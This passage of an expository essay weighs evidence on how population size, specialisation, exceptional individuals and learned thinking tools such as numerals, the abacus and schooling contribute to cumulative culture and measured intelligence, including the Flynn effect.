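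Vaesen and colleagues looked for studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Of the eight they found, only two supported population size: Kline and Boyd's, and another of 45 farming and herding societies. Most of the others linked complex tools to environmental risk, the danger that a food supply will fail. *Expanding the causal menu* likewise reports that risk predicts hunter-gatherers' toolkits better than population density does.

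Henrich and colleagues object that these studies count the wrong people. In their theory, N is the number of people who share information, and hunter-gatherers often learn from neighbouring groups, so a census of one group may be a poor measure of N. The objection is sound, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, because a supporter can blame any failed prediction on unmeasured contact. Oceanic islands are a better test than most, since the sea limits contact and makes contact easier to judge.

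Results from farmers are more favourable. In a sample of 40 farming and herding groups, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues found that larger populations had more tools and more complicated ones (*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, 2013). Farming societies matter most for the last ten thousand years, so these findings give premise 3 some support. But they don't show that Henrich's mechanism was responsible. As Vaesen and colleagues point out, larger societies also have more specialists, who can master harder crafts because they needn't learn all the others.

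### Experiments with group size

Laboratory experiments can change the size of a group while keeping everything else the same. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues taught 366 male students two tasks in a computer game, one easy (drawing an arrowhead) and one hard (drawing a fishing net). Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes how the students played in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 for 15 rounds, and could look between rounds at how another member had done the task. Larger groups were better at retaining and improving both skills.

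Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded that larger groups had done worse. In *Derex et al. reply* (2014), Derex estimated that a player working alone would have an 80 per cent chance of making only arrowheads by the last round. The chance that nobody in a group makes nets is then 0.8 raised to the power of the number of members. The table shows this chance alongside the results.

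| Group size | Chance that nobody makes nets | Groups in which nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 8 of 15 |
| 4 | 41% | 5 of 12 |
| 8 | 17% | 2 of 12 |
| 16 | 3% | 1 of 12 |

The results are close to what chance would produce if group size had no effect on individuals. Derex found that members of larger groups were somewhat more likely to make nets, but the difference was not statistically significant. So the experiment shows that a larger group is more likely to contain someone who maintains a difficult skill, but not that belonging to a larger group makes a person more skilful.

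Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) also found an effect on skill. They asked students to reproduce a picture with unfamiliar image-editing software and then pass on what they had learned, for ten generations. Some could learn from one member of the previous generation and others from five. By the end, the weakest student who learned from five people was doing better than the strongest who learned from one. A second experiment began with people trained to tie complicated knots. Skill declined in both conditions, but it fell faster and further when each learner had only one person to learn from, resembling the Tasmanian pattern on a small scale.

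Having more models to copy can also hinder improvement. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), 543 students made paper planes after looking at one, two or four planes from the previous generation. With one model, planes flew 1.21 metres further after eight generations. With two models they gained 0.22 metres, and with four they lost 0.23, changes too small to distinguish from chance. The larger sets contained better planes, but students copied less accurately when they had more to look at.

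The two experiments differed in how easily a learner could ignore bad examples. Muthukrishna's students saw everyone's score, and most chose to study only the best performer. Fay and colleagues made their students examine every plane for a fixed time. Henrich's model assumes that learners can find the best person and attend only to her, so the paper plane experiment shows what happens when that assumption fails. A larger real population will help only if people can tell who is good at what.

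Connecting everyone in a population to everyone else is also not always best. In 2016 Derex and Boyd had groups of players combine ingredients into remedies for an imaginary virus. Two separate lines of development each led to fairly good remedies, but making the best ones required products from both. Fully connected groups tended to settle on whichever line succeeded first, while partly connected groups more often explored both and so developed better remedies.

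Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, suggest a similar explanation for the long neglect of the electric car, which made up over a third of American car production in 1900. After Ford's Model T beat electric cars on price and range, hardly anyone worked on improving them for a century. Henrich and Muthukrishna accept that a population can be too well connected, but think that most societies in history were not connected enough. In *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, a simulation of separate populations, migration likewise produces new inventions by bringing together ideas that had developed apart.

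In *The neural underpinnings of repeated skill transfer in human cultural evolution*, a 2025 experiment, chains of learners passed on five knots. Errors built up with each generation, and people scored 5.00 on average for the figure-eight knot but only 3.73 for the sheet bend. Even among simple knots, some are harder to pass on, and α is meant to capture this difference. Similar measurements for bone points and baskets could help resolve the Tasmanian dispute about population size.

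### How much individual reasoning contributes

The psychologist Steven Pinker, as quoted by Muthukrishna and Henrich, instead holds that inventions arise when "some person knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity". If he is right, copying mainly spreads and preserves what individuals have worked out.

Derex and colleagues challenged this view in 2019 with an experiment in which students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track by moving four weights along its spokes. The students worked in 14 chains of five, with five attempts each, and every student after the first in each chain saw the settings and speeds of the previous student's last two attempts. The wheels got faster from one student to the next. But when the researchers tested the students' understanding of the physics by asking which of two wheels would roll faster, later students did no better than the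 first ones.

In another version, students could also write down a theory for the next person. Most theories were incomplete, and they led later students to neglect part of the problem without making the wheels any faster. These results show that people can improve a technology without understanding it, but not that they do so without thinking. François Osiurak and colleagues argued in 2021 that practical reasoning about mechanics, which a person may be unable to put into words, still matters for such improvements.

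Derex and colleagues also tested directly how much one person can do. In 2024, they had 570 people play a game in which players combined simple tools into more advanced ones. Some worked in chains of four, for 25 minutes each, and inherited a record of their predecessor's discoveries. Others worked alone in four 25-minute sessions on separate days, with only their own records. Scores were about equal after the first session, but the lone players were far ahead by the end.

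Lone players did better partly because they had less to relearn. Before their last session they needed about three minutes to rebuild what they already had, while the last person in a chain needed almost nine. This result is a reason not to assume that whatever a chain produces is beyond any individual. It applies less to real traditions, because the lone players had 100 minutes for a 100-minute problem, and nobody has several lifetimes to reinvent farming or metalworking. Derex and colleagues doubt that any experiment could test whether a technology is beyond what one person could invent in a lifetime.

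Pinker could be right that most improvements come from someone thinking hard, and Henrich could still be right that a population too small to pass them on will lose them. Henrich's model allows for both because the spread β includes lucky accidents and deliberate experiments, and the formula gives the same result for either. The disagreement is about how large improvements usually are. Individual ability will determine the pace of improvement if people often make large leaps, but population size and copying will matter more if most improvements are small. Chater and Christiansen (2025) take the second view in *Social Tinkering*, arguing that human culture became complex largely through the gradual accumulation of ad hoc changes.

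### Whether accumulation feeds back on itself

In Henrich's formula, the skill a group gains each generation depends on N, α and β, but not on how much the group already knows. If those three quantities stay the same, the group gains the same amount every generation. Its knowledge accumulates without increasing its ability to gain more, so the process is not recursive self-improvement. Cumulative culture becomes recursive only if what people have learned changes N, α or β.

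It can plausibly change all of them. Better ways of getting food support more people, which raises N. Teaching, writing, tricks for memorising and simpler methods of making the same thing all reduce α. A larger stock of ideas offers more combinations to try, which may raise β. Muthukrishna and Henrich give languages as an example of culture reducing α. People use languages to pass on skills, and languages become easier to learn over generations of use.

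Accumulated knowledge also takes time to learn, and each generation has to learn it before adding to it. In the 2024 experiment, the second person in a chain spent 20 per cent of the session rebuilding the inherited tools, and the fourth spent 35 per cent. Derex and colleagues cite models in which this share grows until people spend all their time catching up and progress stops. A population can postpone that point by teaching more efficiently or by having each person learn only part of the knowledge.

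## Specialisation, numbers and exceptional individuals

When people specialise, a population can know far more than any one member has time to learn. Chiang makes this a large part of his case in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021). He thinks technology advances because billions of people with good tools draw on one another's work. He writes that a "technological explosion" needs people, "and the more the better". The claim combines specialisation with numbers and leaves open how much depends on a few exceptional people.

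### What dividing the work adds

In *Of the Division of Labor*, the opening chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a small workshop where ten men made pins. One man drew out the wire, another straightened it, a third cut it, and so on through about eighteen operations. Together they made more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith thought an untrained man working alone could not make 20 in a day.

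The difference is at least 240 times, though not all of it comes from splitting the work, because the ten men also had training and some machinery. Smith's figures for nails are a fairer comparison. A blacksmith who had never made nails could make 200 or 300 a day, and one who made them as a sideline could make 800 to 1,000. Boys whose only trade had been nail-making could make more than 2,300.

Practice was one of Smith's three explanations. He also thought that specialists lose less time switching between jobs, and that someone who attends to one operation all day is more likely to think of a machine for it. He applied the same reasoning to "philosophers", his word for people who observe and think for a living. As they specialised in different branches, each became more expert in his own, and science as a whole grew.

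None of this requires anyone to have a special gift. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, assume that all workers start out identical and differ only in what they learn. Smith held a similar view of real people, arguing in his next chapter, *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, that differences in talent between professions are often more the effect of the division of labour than its cause.

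This example illustrates Becker and Murphy's reasoning with invented numbers. Two people make carts, and each cart needs a set of wheels and a body. Each person has twelve months to divide between learning and making. The number of wheel sets or bodies a person makes equals the months spent learning to make them multiplied by the months spent making them.

| | Months learning each craft practised | Months making each part | Carts from two people |
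|---|---|---|---|
| Each makes whole carts | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| One makes wheels, the other bodies | 6 | 6 | 36 |

Someone who makes whole carts has six months for each craft and does best by splitting them evenly, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 sets of wheels and 9 bodies. A specialist has twelve months for one craft and makes 6 × 6 = 36 parts. Two specialists, one in each craft, therefore produce 36 carts, twice the 18 that two people making whole carts would produce.

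Specialists know more between them without studying for longer. Two people who make whole carts each spend six months learning the same things, so together they know no more than either does alone. Two specialists also spend six months each, but they learn different things, so together they know more. In Henrich's model everyone tries to master the same skill, whereas here the wheel-maker benefits from knowledge of cart bodies without learning it.

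In Becker and Murphy's general version, output per person before any costs of working together is

y = A H^γ n^θ

where n is the number of people who share out the tasks, H is general knowledge and A is the level of technology. The exponent γ measures how much general knowledge helps, and θ measures how much people improve at a task by studying it. In the cart example θ is 1, so doubling n doubles y.

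Specialists have to communicate, trust one another and make parts that fit, and some will leave the work to others. This formula implies that the best team would include everyone because it omits these problems, which grow with the size of the team. If they reduced output by nine carts per person, the cart-makers would gain nothing by specialising.

General knowledge makes larger teams worthwhile. Suppose a team of n people makes 12n carts per person and loses n² carts per person to coordination. The best team has six members, who each make 72 carts and lose 36, leaving 36. If new knowledge raises production from 12n to 24n carts per person, the best team has twelve members, and each is left with 144 carts. The knowledge doubles what a team of any given size makes before coordination losses, but net output per person quadruples because the best team is also larger and divides its work more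 finely.

Becker and Murphy argue that the influence runs in both directions, since specialisation also makes acquiring knowledge more rewarding. This loop is closer to recursive self-improvement than the fixed gain per generation in Henrich's formula. In their model, the loop can speed up, hold steady or fade, depending on how soon people reach the limits of what they can absorb and how steeply coordination costs rise.

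Specialisation has grown. Becker and Murphy estimate that no more than 15 per cent of physicians in the nineteenth century were specialists, compared with over 75 per cent of American physicians by about 1990. They also cite Smith's fear that a man who spent his life on a few simple operations would become "stupid and ignorant". If Smith was right, specialisation can reduce many workers' developed ability.

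### The burden of knowledge

Isaac Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the “Death of the Renaissance Man”*, points out that one must first climb up their backs, and that the climb gets longer as knowledge grows. Inventors can respond by studying longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or by learning a narrower part of what is known, which makes them more dependent on colleagues.

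The microprocessor is an example of the second response. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out its architecture but did not know how to turn it into a working chip. Federico Faggin knew how, and he was probably the only person in the world who did, according to a history that Jones quotes.

To see whether such cases were becoming more typical, Jones used records of 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999. He found three trends:

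- **Later starts.** Among people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade.
- **Narrower fields.** Inventors working alone became less likely to switch fields between one patent and the next, which Jones interprets as a 6 per cent increase in specialisation per decade.
- **Larger teams.** The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 areas of technology.

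The evidence on age is the weakest of the three. Patents do not give dates of birth, so Jones looked inventors up on a public website of birthdays. He found a unique match for only about a quarter of those he searched for, and they were not a random sample.

Inventors start hardly any later in fields with more to learn. In 31 of the 36 areas, the average age at first invention was about 29. Average team size varied much more, from 1.41 inventors for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs. Jones explains this by career choice. If designing drugs took ten more years of study than designing toys and paid no better over a lifetime, people would choose toys. Newcomers to a demanding field therefore study for about as long as anyone else and learn a smaller part of it. Over time, a growing population enlarges the market for inventions, which makes longer study worthwhile in every field.

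Jones and two co-authors found a similar move towards teamwork in 19.9 million research papers. The average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years. Expensive laboratories can't be the whole reason, because teamwork also grew in mathematics, where the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19 to 57 per cent. In the 1950s the most cited papers in science tended to have a single author. By 2000 a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations.

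That advantage looks smaller per author. In the 1990s, science papers with two authors received only 1.74 times as many citations as papers with one. Citations are a rough measure of value, and teamwork may account for less of the advantage if able scientists find collaborators more easily. Cheaper communication could also have encouraged larger teams. But the burden of knowledge explains why teams, later starts and narrower fields should all appear together.

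Jones's model also gives the number of people a more important role than Chiang's essay suggests. Each inventor contributes less as the burden of knowledge grows, but progress continues because a growing population supplies more inventors. Such a civilisation may advance steadily even as its research productivity falls.

### Simultaneous discovery and the supply of talent

If progress depends mainly on shared knowledge and the number of people, particular discoverers should be replaceable. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at the theory of natural selection. Muthukrishna and Henrich point out that both had read Thomas Malthus on population and Robert Chambers's *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation*, and had travelled among islands. At least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan, who made some modifications and succeeded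 commercially. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Scheele, Priestley and Lavoisier all have a claim to having discovered oxygen.

Such cases fit the collective-brain view that no innovation depends on one particular person, which Russell and Muthukrishna defend in an article for the economics website Evonomics. The view is plausible, at least for the discoveries on the list. But that does not mean almost anyone could have made them, since many people had read Malthus without thinking of natural selection.

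Suppose only one person in a million could make a certain discovery. A country of 20 million would have 20 such people, and two of them might well make the discovery within a few years of each other. Neither would be indispensable, but without any of the 20, the country would have had to wait. Simultaneous discovery shows that more than one person could do the work, but such people may still be very rare.

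Chiang supports his view with the later careers of James Watson and Francis Crick, who published the structure of DNA in 1953. Both stayed active for decades, but other people invented the techniques for reading DNA and for copying it cheaply. He argues that repeated breakthroughs come from a field with many people in it. The example is a good reason to doubt that two brilliant people could replace a whole field, but it doesn't show how the field would have fared with less able members.

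Chiang also asks how large a population is needed for a Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs. It must be much larger than the number of scientists who worked on the project, because only one person in several thousand can get a doctorate in physics. Chiang thinks it took the combined populations of the United States and Europe to supply the team. If ability made no difference, a project that needed a thousand physicists could train any thousand people. On his argument, then, a large population is valuable partly because it contains more people with rare abilities.

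The number of people with a rare ability can grow without any change in the average. If an ability follows a bell curve and a certain kind of research requires someone 3.5 standard deviations above average, about one person in 4,300 qualifies. A world of five million people, a plausible figure for ten thousand years ago, would have had about 1,200 such people, most of whom would have spent their lives getting food. A world of eight billion would have nearly 1.9 million. Raising the average by 0.2 standard deviations, or three IQ points, would only slightly more than double the number at either date.

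Average ability may not have risen over time, but differences in ability among people alive at the same time could still matter. Something that stays constant can't explain a change, but the change may still depend on it. A constant supply of oxygen doesn't explain why a fire grows when someone adds wood, but the fire couldn't burn without it.

### What exceptional people add

It is hard to measure how much an outstanding scientist helps others, because good scientists choose to work together. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) avoided this problem by studying the collaborators of 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active. They compared these collaborators with similar researchers whose own eminent collaborators were still alive. After the death, a collaborator's quality-adjusted output of papers fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did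 not recover.

These scientists had 47 collaborators each on average. If all 47 normally produced about the same amount, a loss of that size for each would add up to the work of two to four people, in addition to the dead scientist's own work. Collaborators who worked on closely related topics lost more, as did those whose star had been more heavily cited. Collaborators of stars with good connections to research funders did not lose more than others. Azoulay and colleagues therefore think the collaborators mainly lost an irreplaceable source of ideas rather than patronage.

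Science as a whole may have lost less than the collaborators did. According to MIT News, the researchers suggest that as one circle of scientists contracts after such a death, another may slowly expand to take its place. The study also can't separate a star's natural ability from decades of expertise. Faggin was hard to replace because of what he had learned, whatever his natural gifts.

Mathematics competitions can measure ability before a career begins. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed 4,710 teenagers who took part in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Those with higher scores were more likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, and they later produced more papers and received more citations. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely as people with doctorates from the ten leading departments to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest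 honours in mathematics. Only about ten participants won the medal, so that ratio is less reliable than the findings on papers and citations, which draw on thousands of people.

Circumstances also mattered. Participants from low-income countries produced 34 per cent fewer papers and received 56 per cent fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same score. Agarwal and Gaule take no position on how much of a teenager's score comes from innate ability and how much from practice, so they are measuring developed ability. Their results suggest that people who differ in this ability at eighteen will differ greatly in what they discover, and that some of the world's talent is wasted.

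Exceptional knowledge may also matter for whole economies. Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer (2015) used subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, a reference work of the French Enlightenment, to estimate where France's knowledge elites lived in the eighteenth century. Cities with more subscribers per head grew faster once French industrialisation had begun. Literacy was higher in more developed places, but it did not predict which cities would grow. Because subscribers were educated and usually well off, the finding is evidence for the importance of a skilled minority but offers little evidence about their natural talent.

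In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, Yudkowsky gives a more direct comparison of one mind with many. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, played a game against thousands of people who coordinated in an online forum under the guidance of four chess masters. Kasparov won, and Yudkowsky infers that people "often just don't agglomerate very efficiently", probably because speech connects brains so slowly.

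The game is a striking counterexample to the idea that enough ordinary people can always match an exceptional one, but it is only one game, and chess offers little scope for specialisation. A chess move depends on the whole board, so a thousand players can't each master one part of it and combine their results, as wheel-makers and body-makers can. A larger team mainly adds more suggestions, and someone still has to recognise the best one. A single genius would be at a much greater disadvantage in a task like designing a microprocessor, which needs several kinds of expertise.

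Kasparov also had help from other people, since he had generations of recorded games to study and strong opponents to learn from. MIRI accepts in its reply that even the most talented person, if they had to reinvent Go strategy alone, could not expect to beat a professional of the lowest rank. Both sides in Kasparov's game drew on the same chess tradition, and he had mastered more of it than thousands of weaker players could bring together.

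## Whether learned thinking tools make a person more intelligent

Chiang thinks that learning from generations of other chess players made Kasparov better equipped but not more intelligent. In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, he imagines a multiplication contest between someone who uses Arabic numerals and someone who uses Roman numerals. He argues that the first person has an advantage but isn't smarter, just as a person who tightens a bolt with a wrench isn't stronger than a person who has only pliers. To compare their strength, one would have to give them the same tool. Chiang likewise argues that Newton must already have been very intelligent to invent calculus, and that inventing it didn't make him more so.

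The analogy fits wrenches better than numerals, because much of a numeral system ends up inside the person who uses it.

### Multiplying 26 by 17

Multiplying 26 by 17 in Arabic numerals takes four single-digit multiplications: 6 × 7, 2 × 7, 6 × 1 and 2 × 1. The position of each digit shows whether it counts ones or tens, so the products stand for 42, 140, 60 and 200, which add up to 442.

In Roman numerals the numbers are XXVI and XVII. Each has four symbols, and every symbol in one must multiply every symbol in the other, which makes sixteen multiplications:

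1. Each X in XXVI turns XVII into CLXX. There are two of them, so write this twice.
2. The V turns XVII into L, XXV, V and V.
3. The I leaves XVII as it is.
4. Gathering up the symbols gives CC LLL XXXXXXX VVVV II.
5. Exchange four Vs for two Xs, then five of the nine Xs for an L, then the four Ls for two Cs. The answer is CCCCXXXXII, or CDXLII in the shorter modern spelling.

Multiplying in Roman numerals takes more writing but less memory than multiplying in Arabic numerals. The Roman method requires knowing only a few facts, such as that V times V is XXV, whereas the Arabic method requires the whole multiplication table up to 9 × 9. *Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices* (Schlimm and Neth, 2008) simulated both methods and also found that written calculation in Roman numerals is less mentally demanding. It concluded that the two systems are computationally similar, contrary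 to the usual view.

Actual Romans would also have used a tool in Chiang's contest. According to World History Commons' *History of Pre-Modern Math*, nobody did arithmetic with Roman numerals. People moved counters on a board with lines for ones, tens and hundreds, using methods much like modern written arithmetic, and wrote only the result in numerals. With Arabic numerals, people could use one system both to calculate and to record the result.

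Chiang is right that notation can make a calculation easier without changing the native capacity of the person doing it. But the multiplication table, unlike a wrench, stays in the memory of the person who learned it.

### A tool that works without paper

Some children in India, China and Japan learn to calculate on an abacus and then without one, by picturing the beads and moving them in their imagination, so an observer would see no tool. *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus* reports that practised users can do this while talking, because they hold the picture in visual memory and don't need words to keep track of the numbers.

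Barner, Alvarez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format*, tested how the training affects other mental abilities. They randomly divided 204 children at a school for poor families in Vadodara, India, into two groups. For three years both groups had three extra hours of mathematics a week, which one group spent on the abacus and the other on the standard curriculum. The table shows how far ahead the abacus group was at the end, in standard deviations.

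| Test | Lead of the abacus group |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | +0.60 |
| Remembering words or sounds for a short time | +0.26 |
| Remembering positions for a short time | +0.05 |
| Rotating shapes in the mind | −0.06 |
| Abstract pattern puzzles | −0.14 |

The average child taught the abacus did better at arithmetic than about 73 per cent of the others. None of the differences on the other four tests was large enough to rule out chance. Children whose memory for positions was above average at the start gained most from the abacus, and the rest did no better with it than with ordinary lessons. So the training seems to have drawn on an ability that some children already had, without strengthening it.

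The result comes from one school, and the abacus group happened to start ahead on two of the four mathematics tests, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Some other studies report better memory after abacus training. Ansah, Nyarko and colleagues (2025), in *Visuospatial working memory of abacus trained and untrained children*, found an improvement among 90 trained children compared with 100 untrained ones, but they didn't assign the children to groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Experts' advantage is narrow, like the gains of Barner's pupils. *Neural Plasticity following Abacus Training in Humans* reports that three national champions in mental calculation could remember far longer strings of digits than other people, but no more letters or names of fruit.

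The mental abacus is a problem for Chiang's rule that people need the same tools before anyone can compare their intelligence. Handing someone a wrench takes a second, but Barner and colleagues needed more than a hundred hours of lessons to teach the abacus, and the lessons changed the children's developed ability. Applying the rule strictly would mean giving both people the same upbringing, which would leave only differences in native capacity to measure. Chiang's conclusion is therefore true if intelligence means native capacity, but the rule relies on that definition without justifying it.

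Strength is a closer comparison than the wrench. A weightlifter who learns better technique can lift a heavier bar with the same muscles, while one who builds muscle through exercise can also carry a heavier sofa. The mental abacus is like technique because it helps with little besides numbers. The case that culture makes people more intelligent would be stronger if some part of culture worked like exercise and improved their thinking on many unrelated tasks.

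### A century of rising test scores

Intelligence tests sample many tasks, and people's performance on them has improved over time. Test makers set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, and they have to reset the scale periodically because each generation scores higher than the last. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries between 1909 and 2013.

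| Kind of test | Typical task | Average gain per decade, in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid | Find the next item in a series | 4.1 |
| Spatial | Recognise a cube after rotation | 3.0 |
| Full-scale | A mixture of tasks | 2.8 |
| Crystallised | Define a word or name a capital city | 2.1 |

If average IQ scores rose by 2.8 points a decade, the average person of 1909 would score about 71 by the standards of 2013, lower than about 97 per cent of the population. Muthukrishna and Henrich point out that, taken at face value, these figures would mean large parts of earlier generations could barely function, which is plainly untrue. Genes can't explain the rise, because selection works far too slowly.

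The largest gains came on fluid tests, which is surprising because these tests call for the least taught knowledge. Flynn's explanation was that modern life trains people to classify things and reason about abstractions. He suggested that someone in 1900, if asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The credited answer on the test is that both are mammals. Henrich and Muthukrishna similarly argue that industrial societies cultivate analytic thinking because their schools and workplaces reward it. If they are right, the habit of looking for abstract rules is itself a cognitive tool, and it has more uses than the abacus.

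Other causes probably contributed. Pietschnig and Voracek consider better food, less disease, smaller families and less lead in the blood, among other explanations. A well-fed child may do better on a test without having learned any new way to think. Farming and medicine are also products of culture, but here they would have helped the brain develop without changing how people think.

The rise has also slowed. Gains on crystallised tests had almost stopped by the period from 1987 to 2011, and in several countries scores have fallen. In Norway, where the army tests young men before military service, scores rose until the men born in about 1975 and then declined. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg compared brothers born between 1962 and 1991. They found both the rise and the fall between brothers with the same mother and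 father. The fall would not have appeared there if it had happened because parents with low scores were having more children. In *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019), Bratsberg and Rogeberg conclude that the causes are environmental, though they couldn't identify them.

One suggestion is that people stopped practising what the tests measure. Norwegian arithmetic and vocabulary scores fell sharply from the mid-1990s, and *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* cites researchers who attribute this to digital calculators and old-fashioned words in the vocabulary test. Neither explanation would imply weaker native capacity, though getting worse at arithmetic would still be a loss of developed ability.

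### What schooling and reading do

The Flynn effect has many causes, so evidence about schooling is more useful for judging the effect of teaching. Children who score well tend to stay at school longer, so simply comparing graduates with early leavers is misleading. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined studies that dealt with this problem in different ways and together covered over 600,000 people.

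| What the studies compared | IQ points per extra year of school |
|---|---|
| People with equal scores in childhood who then had different amounts of schooling | 1.2 |
| People from before and after a law that lengthened schooling | 2.1 |
| Children of nearly the same age on either side of the birthday limit for starting school | 5.2 |

The average was 3.4 points. The studies of birthdays mostly tested children soon after the extra year, which may partly explain their higher figure. Henrich and Muthukrishna quote the paper's conclusion that education is the "most consistent, robust, and durable method yet to be identified for raising intelligence".

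A Norwegian reform that raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine added about 3.7 IQ points per extra year of schooling, according to a study that Muthukrishna and Henrich cite. Nobody knows whether twelve years of school add twelve times as much as one, so it would be wrong to multiply this figure by a person's total years of schooling. Muthukrishna and Henrich also describe tests of the Tsimane, who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. Age accounted for 52 per cent of the variation in children's scores in villages with schools, but less than 1 per cent in villages without them, where older children did hardly any better than younger ones. The villages may have differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that schooling causes part of what looks like natural growth in children's intelligence.

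Learning to read changes the brain. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010), scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal. Ten couldn't read, 22 had learned as adults, and 31 had learned as children. In people who could read, written words produced a strong response in an area on the left side of the visual system, and areas that process speech responded more strongly to spoken sentences. Most of the changes also appeared in people who had learned as adults. Part of the area that specialised in writing responded slightly less to faces, which suggests that reading and face recognition compete for space in the brain.

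These results count against the idea that culture accumulates while the mind stays physically unchanged. They don't show that readers are more intelligent, because learning anything must change the brain somehow. *A Second Human Singularity?*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, gives the example of London taxi drivers, whose brains change as they memorise the street map. Few people would say that memorising the map makes the drivers more intelligent.

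### Whether general intelligence has risen

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single quantity called *g*, or general intelligence, which some tests reflect more closely than others. Critics of the Flynn effect argue that its gains are "hollow", meaning that people have become better at certain tests but *g* has not changed.

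One way to examine this is to ask whether the tests have measurement invariance, which means that they measure the same thing in the same way in both generations. Suppose that a person's expected score on a test is

a + λ*g*

where a is the score of someone with average *g*, and λ is how much the score rises with each unit of *g*. For the test to be invariant, a and λ must be the same for both generations. Two people with the same *g* will then have the same expected score, whenever they were born.

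Imagine that one unit of *g* adds 6 points to a vocabulary test and 5 points to a puzzle test. A later generation scores 2 points higher on vocabulary and 10 points higher on puzzles. If only *g* had changed, the puzzle gain would mean a rise of two units, and vocabulary scores would have risen by 12 points instead of 2. Something besides *g* must therefore have changed. Perhaps puzzles of that type had become common in classrooms, which would raise scores on the puzzle test alone.

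Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2004) compared generations in five sets of test results and found that higher underlying abilities couldn't fully explain the score gains in any of them. In *To g or Not to g?*, Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026) studied 1,187 American twins who took three successive versions of the same test between 1957 and 1999. Gains were larger than general intelligence (*g*) would predict on tests of reasoning with pictures and blocks, and smaller on verbal tests. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* found that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between different tests weakened.

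The evidence on schooling is similar. In 2015 Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary examined 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at eleven and a range of tests at about seventy. People with more education did better on the later tests than their childhood scores predicted. The results best fitted a model in which education improved particular skills directly, without raising *g*.

Flynn answered the charge of hollowness with an analogy to the decathlon. Athletes who sprint well also tend to jump well, so one could calculate a general athletic ability from their results. If the public became obsessed with sprinting, a generation of athletes might run much faster but jump hardly any higher. Their general athletic ability would show no clear rise, even though they had become faster runners. Similarly, *g* describes how abilities correlate among people at one time, and those abilities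 need not all improve together over time. Giangrande and colleagues note a related argument that better conditions let people specialise, so one should expect uneven gains.

This is a good argument that people gained some real ability, provided that the gains extend beyond the test. A person who has learned to look for abstract rules can use the habit in a laboratory or a court, but familiarity with a type of puzzle has few other uses. We can't tell from test scores alone how much of the rise came from each.

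The same caution applies to the recent declines in scores. The Nordic review mentions a study of Norwegian recruits that traced changes in scores partly to shifts in how the test worked. However, *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* found a fall in reasoning about figures on a test that passed the check for measurement invariance, so a change in how the test worked can't explain that fall. The study covers only one ability in one country.

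On present evidence, culture has made people better at a wide range of mental tasks but has not clearly improved any general ability those tasks share.

### Mechanisms that people may learn from one another

In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people inherit skills and beliefs through culture, and also many of the mental mechanisms they use to learn them from others. Most researchers who study cultural evolution assume that people inherit these mechanisms genetically. Heyes calls the culturally inherited mechanisms "gadgets", and her list includes imitation, the ability to work out what other people are thinking, and language.

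She uses literacy as her model. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so people can't have evolved genes for reading. Yet the readers Dehaene studied had a brain area specialised for it, in much the same place in each person, and practised readers can't help reading a word they see. Researchers who didn't know the history of reading might have taken it for an instinct.

Imitating a facial expression looks harder to learn, because a baby can feel her own mouth open but can't see it. Heyes argues that babies learn to do it because adults constantly imitate them. When a baby opens her mouth and her father does the same, she sees the movement while feeling it, and after enough repetitions the sight alone prompts the action. This requires only the ability to associate things that occur together, which many animals have. Heyes accepts that genes gave humans a stronger version of this ability,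 along with better self-control and a greater interest in faces and voices.

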